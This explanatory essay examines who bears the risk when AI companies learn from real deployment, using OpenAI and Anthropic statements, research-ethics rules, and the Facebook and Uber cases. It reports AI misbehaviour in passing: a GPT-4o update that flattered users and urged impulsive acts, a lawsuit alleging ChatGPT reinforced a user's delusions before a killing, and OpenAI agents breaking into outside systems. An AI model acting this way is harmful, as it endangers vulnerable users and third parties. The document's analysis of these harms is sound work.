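# Who bears the costs of learning from AI deployment when average risk looks small

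## What learning from deployment is, and how an average can hide a group

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn how safe their products are partly by releasing them. They test a chatbot in-house, open it to millions of people, and use what they observe to correct it or build its successor. Iterative deployment means releasing successive versions of a system and using what happens in real use to make later ones safer. Companies defend it partly on the grounds that real use reveals problems that tests miss, and that serious harm is rare relative to the number of users.

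However, rare harms may fall mostly on people in a mental health crisis, on children, or on people who never chose to use the product, while everyone who uses the next version benefits from the lessons. Early release therefore raises a question of fairness as well as safety: who may a company put at risk in order to learn, and under what conditions?

### What a company observes, and who gains from it

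OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has defended learning from deployment for years. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it cannot predict every way people will use or abuse its technology, so "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it releases new systems gradually to a widening group. In a later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI reasoned that if very capable AI were to arrive in one jump, it would make sense to treat today's weaker systems with outsized caution, as the company did when it at first held back its GPT-2 model. It now expects a continuous series of systems instead, and sees studying the current one as the way to make the next one safe. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disputed this account and objected that the statement tips OpenAI toward releasing a model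 unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

The richest material a company collects after release is its users' conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Software picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and graded each for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. Companies can also use old conversations to test new models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company took about 1.3 million past conversations, removed the older model's reply, had a newer model write its own, and counted the undesirable replies. OpenAI can run this test before releasing a model, but the conversations come from earlier releases, and only from users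 who let the company use their data to improve its models. OpenAI does not expect the test to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

Companies also collect ratings and usage figures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how these can mislead. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, as did those of an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Within days the company began withdrawing it. The model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, which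 raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. A weekend of real use had exposed a fault that the tests missed, as defenders of iterative deployment would predict, but average user approval had favoured the launch.

Complaints and incidents reach a company more haphazardly. OpenAI said that answers users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. But a person who has suffered serious harm may be unable to flag anything, and the company may instead hear from a relative, a reporter or a court. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes one such case. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions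 and told him that she was watching him. OpenAI did not address the merits of the allegations and said that it would review the filings. The estate also alleges that OpenAI has declined to hand over the full chat history. If so, the company holds much of the evidence about what happened, which the family lacks.

The safety lessons mainly benefit people who use later versions. Anthropic used its findings on personal guidance to build training material for its next models. In a stress test, the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice halved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, although Anthropic could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new material. Many of the people whose conversations revealed the fault will have benefited by going on to use the better model, but a user who died or lost a job in the meantime did not benefit. The company also gains, because observations that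 make a product safer can make it more useful and easier to sell.

### Aggregate risk, group risk and the people an average leaves out

Aggregate risk is the total expected harm across all the people affected, and average risk is that total divided by the number of people. Group risk is the chance of serious harm for a member of one identifiable group. If the group is small, its risk can be high even when the average is low.

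Vulnerable users are people who, through age, illness, crisis or circumstance, are more likely to suffer harm or less able to protect themselves. A chatbot answer that is harmless to most people can be dangerous to them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this with health and financial advice from three leading chatbots. A language model graded each answer twice on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular person whose profile a health or finance professional had written. The profiles varied in income and debt, isolation, chronic illness and technical literacy. Answers that scored 5, "safe", for the generic user scored 3, "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable people and 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable. The researchers did not check the model's grades against human experts on any large scale, so the size of the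 drop is uncertain, but scores for the most vulnerable people fell for all three chatbots and both subjects.

Vulnerability is also more common than the word "rare" suggests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. At that rate, 100 million conversations would include about 333,000 with such signs. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, the most common of the severe problems they looked for, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. These figures count conversations rather than people, and they mostly measure the potential for harm rather than harm that occurred.

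Bystanders are people harmed by a system they did not choose to use. In medical ethics, UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* applies the same concept to people who face risk from a trial they did not sign up for. Adams, who according to her estate never used ChatGPT, would be a bystander. Statistics can leave out someone in her position entirely, because a rate of harm per user counts only users.

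Anthropic's study of personal guidance shows how an average can hide large differences. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic aimed its training at relationships, which had the most sycophantic conversations, although spirituality had a higher rate. This was a reasonable way to reduce the total, and the improvement spread to other topics. But a company that always works on the problem with the most cases will tend to reach small groups last, however high their rate. These figures compare topics rather than groups of people, and most sycophantic replies do no serious harm.

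### An invented update

In a hypothetical example, a product has 100 million users, of whom 150,000, or 0.15%, form a vulnerable group, G. The company develops an update that lowers the yearly risk of serious harm for everyone else but raises it for G. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the same share of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

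| Invented figures | People | Yearly risk before, per 100,000 | Yearly risk after, per 100,000 | Cases before | Cases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group G | 150,000 | 100 | 200 | 150 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 99,850,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | about 999 | about 799 |
| All users | 100,000,000 | about 1.15 | about 1.10 | about 1,149 | about 1,099 |

The update adds 150 cases in G and prevents about 200 among everyone else, so aggregate risk improves by about 50 cases. For a member of G, the yearly chance of serious harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. For anyone else, it falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 125,000, a change too small to notice in their own life. G's share of all cases rises from 13% to 27%.

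The average risk is the sum of each group's risk multiplied by its share of users:

average risk = (share in G × risk in G) + (share outside G × risk outside G)

G's share is only 0.0015, so even a large change in its risk has little effect on the total. G's risk could rise to about 233 per 100,000 before the total stopped falling.

An ordinary trial would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose the company gave the update to 1 million randomly chosen users for a year. About 1,500 of them would belong to G, and the company should expect 3 cases among them instead of 1.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a two-week trial, the most likely number of cases in G would be zero with or without the update. Total harm would also be hard to judge, with only about 11 cases a year under either version, which gives a company reason to rely on more plentiful signals, such as ratings.

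The example also assumes that the update causes the change in risk, that the company can tell who belongs to G, and that no bystanders are harmed. A real company may not know these things.

### Harm, observation and loss of access

Learning from deployment can burden people in ways other than serious harm. A company may observe them, and they may lose access to something they relied on.

Being observed can burden users who are never injured. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. Chats can contain health details and other information that people would not type into a form. The burden may be heaviest where safety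 lessons are most needed, because a company has to examine conversations with people in crisis to learn how its product treats them. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that, for chatbots that adapt to each user, trying to discover harms through deeper personalisation risks placing unequal labour and privacy burdens on marginalised users.

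Protective measures tend to reduce access. The company in the example could remove G's risk from the product by shutting out all 150,000 members, but some of them might have nowhere else to turn. Anthropic found people telling Claude that they used AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Milder restrictions also have drawbacks, some of which fall on users outside the vulnerable group. Collins and colleagues reported that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, partly to reduce sycophancy, some users complained that the company had stripped out too much of ChatGPT's personality, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore some of it.

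### Where the disagreement lies

People who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about whether the company may release the update. Withholding it spares 150 people in G, but about 200 other people suffer harm the update would have prevented.

Defenders of early release would judge the update by total harm over time, taking into account the harm that its lessons prevent in later versions, and on the table's figures they would release it. Others regard deployment as research on people. Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". On this view, the company owes its users the safeguards that medicine adopted after its own scandals, including independent review and informed consent. Consent is informed when someone who is able to decide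 understands the risks, agrees freely and can withdraw. A third position refuses to add up small benefits across people and instead compares what each person could object to. Releasing the update exposes a member of G to an extra yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, while withholding it denies anyone else a reduction of 1 in 500,000. A fourth position leaves the decision to the company and relies on the courts to make it pay for the injuries it causes, as Adams's estate is asking a court in California to do.

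The dispute is partly about facts, including whether serious harms are concentrated in small groups, and whether chatbots cause them or merely reach people who were already in danger. If the harms were spread evenly, a low average would accurately describe nearly everyone's risk, and if chatbots did not cause them, a court would have no grounds to make a company pay for them. Another factual question is whether the learning process itself pushes harm onto a minority, for instance because a company tunes its product to the approval of the majority. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

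Finally, a company might be able to learn the same things at less risk to vulnerable people by using simulation, paid volunteers, or a staged rollout, which starts with a small or selected population and expands only if set conditions are met. If such a method works as well and costs little, even someone who cares only about the total has no reason to expose G to the extra risk.

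## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Defenders of early release accept that it will hurt some people, but argue that learning from use does less harm over time than withholding a system until it seems safe. OpenAI has made this case for years, and its leaders repeated it in 2026 after a series of serious incidents.

### Continuous progress and the history of GPT-2

OpenAI argues for early release because it expects AI to improve continuously. Its March 2025 statement on safety and alignment describes the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, as "one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If each system resembles the next, lessons from using the current one apply to its successor, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI adds that gradual release gives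 society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

OpenAI attributes its early caution over GPT-2 to its older expectation of a sudden jump. In 2019 it at first released only a smaller version of the model. Its stated reason, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, was concern that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Brundage praised most of the 2025 statement, Fortune reported, but he disputes OpenAI's account. One of his objections was that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment.

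OpenAI's chief executive came closer to Brundage's account in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). According to The Decoder, he wrote that the fears about GPT-2 had proved overblown, but that the episode gave rise to the strategy of iterative deployment. If so, the strategy includes holding a model back for a while and widening access in steps, and a company can follow it cautiously. The absence of the feared harms does not show that the caution was a mistake, because nobody knew in 2019 how people would use the model, and a gradual release was one way to find out.

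### What tests miss

Real use involves far more people and situations than any test, and rare faults take many conversations to find. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, a company needs about 3/*p* realistic test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, that means about 300,000 test conversations, and a person or program has to recognise the fault when it appears. A popular chatbot can have more conversations than that in a day.

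OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of people inside the company access to the model, and this use exposed failures that the existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so testing has to be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a release.

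This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. However, the users were a few of the company's own people, so the case supports a small, monitored release better than a launch to the public. OpenAI also began with a small user base because the risks of its language models remained poorly understood, according to its older post on language model safety and misuse. GPT-3 and InstructGPT both started as private betas, open only to selected users.

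A small release will still miss very rare faults, so defenders of early release can argue for a wider one. But the harm done before the company notices a fault depends on how well it monitors use. If it notices one in every 100 harmful conversations, an average of 100 will have taken place by the time it notices one. If it notices half of them, the average is two. These averages are the same for a rarer fault, though they take longer to reach. A company that relies on real use to find serious faults therefore has a strong reason to improve its monitoring before it adds users.

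### Failing while the stakes are small

Later systems will be more capable, and more people will depend on them. A fault that does limited damage today could do far more then, so defenders of early release would rather find it now. They also argue that early use helps society learn how to handle AI. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that iterative deployment had brought people into the debate about AI more effectively than if they had never used it. Schools and courts, for instance, can hardly write sensible rules for a technology that nobody around them has tried.

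TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening because of AI* (2026) quotes a Politico interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's preference for lighter regulation means accepting some harm "as society figures out the resilience", though he excluded catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control to AI. In November 2026 he applied the same reasoning to break-ins by OpenAI's own AI agents, whose targets included government systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Citing The New York Times, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) that Altman called these incidents lessons and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

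The case for early release depends on the faults of current models resembling those of later ones. OpenAI itself warns that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. The case also depends on having enough time between systems to learn anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that when capabilities grow exponentially, a company that waits until it observes harm will respond too late.

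Defenders reply that they never proposed to release everything. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, said the company would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Its 2025 statement says that if a model is too dangerous for general release, the company could, for example, restrict it to trusted users or release only the tools the model develops. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

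With these exceptions, the argument covers only harms from which society can recover. That answers much of the worry about catastrophe, but it does little for the people who are hurt, or for a family that cannot recover from a death even though society can. The break-ins also show that the harm can fall on outsiders. OpenAI learned from the break-ins, while Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, had to deal with an intrusion.

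### What delay costs

Holding a product back can also hurt people. In the invented example, delaying the update by six months would spare about 75 members of the vulnerable group, G, but about 100 other people would suffer harm that the update would have prevented. None of those 100 could know that an unreleased version would have protected them, and no reporter or lawyer would take up their case. Defenders of early release can fairly say that a company or regulator that reacts only to visible injuries will be too cautious.

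Altman thinks that holding AI back would forfeit very large benefits. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he would not give up the gains from AI in return for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with it. He also has a political objection to restricting access. Some people think AI is so dangerous that a single laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, which Altman called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic responded that the rules it proposes would apply only to the most advanced models. The worry about concentrated power is a serious reason not to keep AI from the public for years, but a much weaker objection to a company spending another month checking how an update treats people in crisis.

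The most sympathetic version of the argument for early release is that some people, including some of Claude's users, cannot reach or afford a professional, so their alternative to an imperfect chatbot may be no help at all. OpenAI believes that ChatGPT can give people in distress a supportive space and guide them towards friends, family or a professional.

But OpenAI offers this as a belief, without measuring how such users fare. People with no other support are also among those a bad answer can hurt most, so a company would have to study them specifically to learn whether they gain or lose overall. Delaying an update often takes nothing away from users, because they usually keep the version they already have. The argument for early release is strongest when the update would make the product safer for people in crisis, because delay then leaves them with the less safe version.

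### Distress in any large population

Reports of suicidal or delusional users can make a chatbot look dangerous merely because so many people use it. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms and emotional distress occur in every society, and that some conversations will inevitably involve them as the number of users grows.

Some of the harm that befalls a product's users would have happened without the product. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people in a population die by suicide each year, and that a chatbot has 100 million users who are typical of that population. About 10,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. It would be wrong to attribute all of those deaths to the chatbot, or to treat every distressed conversation as an injury it caused.

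The same figures are no reassurance to a company, however. A chatbot that changed the risk by 5% would cause or prevent 500 deaths a year, and the company could not tell which unless it knew the normal rate among people like its users to within a few percent. Distress among users is therefore weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

It also does not settle what the company owes these users. Someone already in danger when they open the chatbot can still get an answer that helps or one that makes things worse. OpenAI evidently accepts this, since it set out to improve those answers.

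### What OpenAI improved in October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped, for instance by writing ideal responses or rating the model's answers. OpenAI reported improvements in three kinds of conversation.

| Kind of conversation | Reduction in non-compliant responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Reduction in undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Compliance on a hard automated test, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 |
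|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% |

A response counts as non-compliant if it does not fully match the behaviour set out in OpenAI's own guidelines. The figures for real use are estimates by OpenAI, which warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The clinicians judged answers to difficult conversations, and any two of them agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI chose the cases in the automated tests because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the earlier GPT-5's score of 27% does not mean that it failed most distressed users in practice.

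All of these figures measure what the model wrote, not what happened to the people who read it. A 65% fall in non-compliant responses does not necessarily mean a 65% fall in injuries, because some bad answers do no damage and a single one might do a great deal. Still, the clinicians' ratings and the estimates from real use have different weaknesses, and both point to a sizeable improvement.

Because the update was aimed at vulnerable people, it is a counterexample to the suspicion that companies learn from the vulnerable only to improve the product for everyone else. OpenAI followed it in May 2026 with a feature to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only as signs build up across many messages. In OpenAI's internal testing, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers produced with and without the feature, so at least in that case, protecting a minority seems to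 have left the majority almost no worse off.

### From later users' gain to earlier users' risk

Even if exposing people to today's system prevents more harm later than it causes now, defenders of early release need a further reason to justify it. The people who bear the risk may not be the people who benefit from what the company learns, and a larger gain for one person does not by itself entitle a company to endanger another.

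The users of GPT-5 in the late summer of 2025 illustrate the gap. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI said at launch that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. The update came seven weeks after the August version that OpenAI used as its baseline. Anyone who turned to GPT-5 in a crisis during those weeks talked to the worse model, and the improvement came too late for some of them. It is also unclear how much the improvement depended on their conversations, because OpenAI used both data from real conversations and ideal answers written by clinicians. Writing those answers didn't require putting anyone at risk.

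Defenders of early release can reply that people take turns bearing its risks. Today's early users benefited from what companies learned from earlier users, and will benefit again from the next version. Someone who does not know when they might face a crisis could reasonably prefer that companies release products early and correct them as people use them. Philosophers call this judging a risk ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, rather than ex post, by the harms people end up suffering.

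This reply is strong, but it depends on how long people stay vulnerable. Suppose the update in the invented example doubles G's yearly risk from 100 to 200 per 100,000, and the company learns enough in the first year to cut it to 50 from then on. Without the release, the risk would have stayed at 100. Someone who stays in G for three years faces a total risk of about 300 per 100,000 either way, and from the fourth year on their total is lower with the release. Someone who joins G in the second year benefits immediately. But a person whose crisis falls entirely in the first year faces twice the risk and gets no later benefit as a member of G. Today's teenagers may be in that position, since they could be adults by the time a company has learned how to protect teenagers.

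Some critics doubt the motives of the people proposing the exchange. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, summed up Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful", TechSpot reported. Altman himself owns no shares in OpenAI, according to 凤凰网, but Brockman's stake is worth at least $30 billion and the company plans to sell shares to the public. Outsiders have a reason to check OpenAI's own estimates of benefit and harm because the company profits from the release, although a financial interest does not make the argument wrong.

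Altman's answer relies more on choice than on total gains. He told Politico that the world should accept some bad things partly for the sake of "people having the agency". Adults take risks with products they find useful, and many would resent a company that refused to let them. This is a good reason to let an informed adult try an imperfect chatbot, but it is much weaker for a child or someone in the middle of a psychotic episode, and it does not apply to a bystander.

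## The case for treating deployment as research on people

Medical researchers also learn by exposing people to things that may hurt them, and since the 1940s have developed rules for when they may do so. Some critics of early release want AI companies to follow similar rules. In their view, a company that releases a product partly to find out how it affects people is experimenting on them and owes them much of what a hospital owes patients in a drug trial.

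### From Nuremberg to Belmont

After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its judges set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now called *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). The first is voluntary consent, which the judges called "absolutely essential". The subject must have the legal capacity to agree, be free from force and deceit, and know the experiment's purpose and foreseeable dangers. Other conditions apply even with consent. For example, the experiment must promise useful results that no other method could provide, and the scientist in charge must be ready to stop it if it seems likely to injure someone.

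The Code forbids an experiment if there is reason beforehand to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, a condition that is hard to apply to a mass-market product. A one-in-a-million risk of death would not rule out a study of 100 people, but in a release to 100 million people it means about 100 deaths. Read literally, the condition would forbid many changes to a popular product, including some that save lives overall. It makes more sense as a limit on the risk to each person.

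Outrage over the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left poor black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about a national commission on research ethics. The commission based *The Belmont Report* (1979) on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens.

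The commission drew its account of justice from history. In the 19th century, poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. The Tuskegee researchers used disadvantaged rural men to study a disease that affected the whole population. Fair subject selection means choosing people for reasons connected with the research question, not because they are easy to reach or manipulate. Researchers should recruit adults before children. If a risky study offers its subjects no treatment, researchers should also recruit less burdened people first, unless the study concerns the burdened group's own condition.

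This rule addresses hidden group risk more directly than consent does. A company could use it to justify studying how a chatbot answers people in a suicidal crisis, because the lessons concern those people and may help them. The company would find it much harder to justify the hypothetical update, which doubles the risk for the vulnerable group, G, and makes everyone else slightly safer. It released the update to everyone rather than singling out G, but the commission warned that injustice can arise from wider social patterns even when researchers choose each subject fairly.

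The Belmont commission accepted that benefits to others can sometimes be enough to justify a risk to research subjects, provided that researchers protect the subjects' rights. Research ethics therefore resembles the case for early release more than the word "experiment" suggests. In both, the value of what is learned can help justify a risk, but research ethics adds conditions that apply however valuable the lessons are.

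### What US rules ask of researchers

US regulations put these principles into practice. The Common Rule, the basic part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), generally requires an institutional review board (IRB) to approve a study before it begins. The board needs at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. It must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge sought, and that the selection of subjects is fair.

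Much depends on whether a study involves more than minimal risk. A risk is minimal if the harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The general definition does not specify whose daily life counts. Members of G already face a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of serious harm, so a board that compared a study's risks with those of G's daily life might accept dangers that it would reject for anyone else. The definition for research on prisoners avoids this problem by referring to healthy people. By that standard, the update's extra risk of 1 in 1,000 looks very large, because it is 100 times the total yearly risk that people outside G faced before the update.

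Further rules protect pregnant women, prisoners and children in research that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds. They are strictest when the participant has nothing to gain.

| Group | Main limits when a study offers the person no direct benefit | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women | No more than minimal risk to the fetus, and only for important biomedical knowledge that no other method can provide | Earlier studies on animals and on women who are not pregnant, where scientifically appropriate |
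| Prisoners | No more than minimal risk in studies of prisons, imprisonment or criminal behaviour; HHS must consult experts before approving research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners | A prisoner or prisoners' representative on the board; risks that volunteers outside prison would accept |
| Children | At most a minor increase over minimal risk, and only for vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Parents' permission, and the child's agreement if the child is capable of giving it |

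HHS can approve a study of children outside these limits if it addresses a serious problem, but only after consulting experts and the public. Without that approval, a company bound by these rules could not expose healthy teenagers to more than minimal risk merely to learn something useful for later users.

The duty to protect subjects continues after a study begins. An IRB can suspend research that has caused unexpected serious harm, and where appropriate, researchers must monitor their data for signs of danger. Large or risky trials often leave this monitoring to a data and safety monitoring board, whose independent experts review the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial. AI companies monitor their products too, but they usually judge the results themselves. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, but no outside board could have required it to.

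### Vulnerability as a label or as layers

Rules based on fixed categories are easy to apply, but they can miss people in danger and restrict people who are not. The bioethicist Florencia Luna objects to treating vulnerability as a label for a whole group. She describes it as a set of layers that a person can gain or lose as circumstances change. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* repeats one of her examples, in which a woman is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but becomes so in a country that limits her reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and illiterate.

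Luna also distinguishes a layer of vulnerability from its trigger, which *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains as the condition that turns a potential harm into an actual one. Suppose a chatbot user has been lonely for years without coming to harm. He then loses his job, stops sleeping and begins talking to the chatbot all night. An age check or a question about diagnoses at sign-up would not have identified him as at risk. Conversely, many people with a psychiatric diagnosis face no special danger from a chatbot, and *Shared decision making in mental health* warns that the label can lead to stigma, overprotection and exclusion from research.

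International guidance has moved in Luna's direction. The World Medical Association's principles for medical research, the *Declaration of Helsinki*, were revised in 2024 and now refer to people "in a situation of more vulnerability" because of factors that may be fixed or may change with context. The declaration permits research on people in particularly vulnerable situations only if the research responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit from the results. PREPARED, a research ethics project, criticised the focus on "some" individuals and groups, arguing that everyone in a vulnerable situation should receive protection.

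The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) takes a similar approach in its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans* (2016). Guideline 15 directs reviewers to particular characteristics, such as a limited capacity to consent or dependence on someone in authority, rather than classifying whole groups as vulnerable.

Some scholars doubt that the concept of vulnerability adds anything to existing concerns about harm and consent. *The concept of ‘vulnerability’ in research ethics* argues that it is still useful if it alerts reviewers to problems they would otherwise miss. That seems right for AI, where a company looking only at average risk can easily miss the risks to a small group.

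Luna's approach is harder for a company to follow than a list of categories. *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities*, on research with Kenyan adolescents living with HIV, summarises her advice to assess how serious and likely each vulnerability is and address the most serious first. It adds that some vulnerabilities become clear only once a study is under way. Defenders of early release could say the same about chatbots. But a company can check a user's age once, whereas noticing that someone is becoming isolated or delusional may require following their intimate conversations for weeks, which increases the burden of being observed.

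### Why most releases fall outside these rules

Few of these rules bind a company that releases a chatbot. The Common Rule applies to research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates under the rule, so it usually doesn't cover a company spending its own money. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a company can say it only wants to improve its own product. According to guidance from Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College, the revised rule leaves "generalizable knowledge" undefined, and each institution should supply its own definition.

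Some of what AI companies do looks like research even on a narrow definition. OpenAI and Anthropic study their users' conversations and publish findings that anyone can learn from. Even if these studies were federally funded, they might not need full review, because the Common Rule exempts studies of existing records if the researchers keep no details that would readily identify people and do not contact them.

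The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted by Marshall University, defines research as any experiment that involves a "test article", such as a new drug or medical device, and one or more people. This definition applies whether or not the experimenter seeks generalizable knowledge. It could cover a chatbot that a company was testing as a treatment for depression, but hardly one sold as a general assistant. Millar and Heppner (2023) note in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* that the FDA also applies lighter rules to low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle.

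Bystanders have even less protection. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them or by using identifiable private data. A pedestrian crossing a road where a company is testing a driverless car would probably not qualify. The rule covers such people mainly through its requirement to report unanticipated problems that put "subjects or others" at risk.

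The ethical boundary between research and practice is less clear. The Belmont commission defined practice as treatment designed solely to benefit the individual patient, and added that a new treatment is not research merely because it is new. But a chatbot update is not practice in this sense either, because the company designs it for millions of people and for its own benefit. The commission wanted any activity with an element of research to be reviewed, although it declined to set policy for social experiments.

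Linnet Taylor argues in Issues in Science and Technology that regulators can no longer assume that an experiment is a bounded activity affecting a single, visible group. Software firms used to issue separate releases, but many now keep products in "continual beta" and observe users in real time. Her examples include tests of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and mobile providers that offer their African customers to firms that want to test new financial technology. People in refugee camps have little ability to switch providers, so these tests raise the old worry about choosing subjects because they are easy to reach. Taylor wants a definition of experimentation that includes digital testing. Regulators would also need to set a threshold of risk so that minor changes, such as a new button colour, don't require review.

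### The Facebook experiment and the death of Elaine Herzberg

In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published the results of an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. As Millar and Heppner describe it, Facebook showed some people fewer positive posts in their news feeds and others fewer negative posts, then analysed the emotional content of what both groups wrote. The researchers concluded that emotions can spread through text. They replied to critics that users had consented by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy.

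Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, put the average effect at about one fewer emotional word per thousand. That tiny average is little comfort without separate results for people who were already depressed. If one user in 1,000 was in a crisis at the time, the experiment included nearly 700 such people.

PNAS, the journal that published the study, later printed an expression of concern, in which it noted that Facebook was a private company with no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The experiment might have passed review anyway. An IRB can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. A board could also have asked Facebook to leave out children and to tell everyone else afterwards, both of which Facebook could have done with little difficulty.

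In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road on foot. The software detected her but did not identify her as a pedestrian, and the distracted safety driver failed to brake in time. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking system to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thought the system might have prevented Herzberg's death. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

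Informed consent could not have protected Herzberg, because Uber had no way to ask every pedestrian in the area, but keeping the car's existing safeguards might have. Millar and Heppner therefore combine consent with two other principles, which they apply to any technology whose use poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing. That includes products that cause harm while working as intended, so it could cover a chatbot that pleases its users by agreeing with their delusions.

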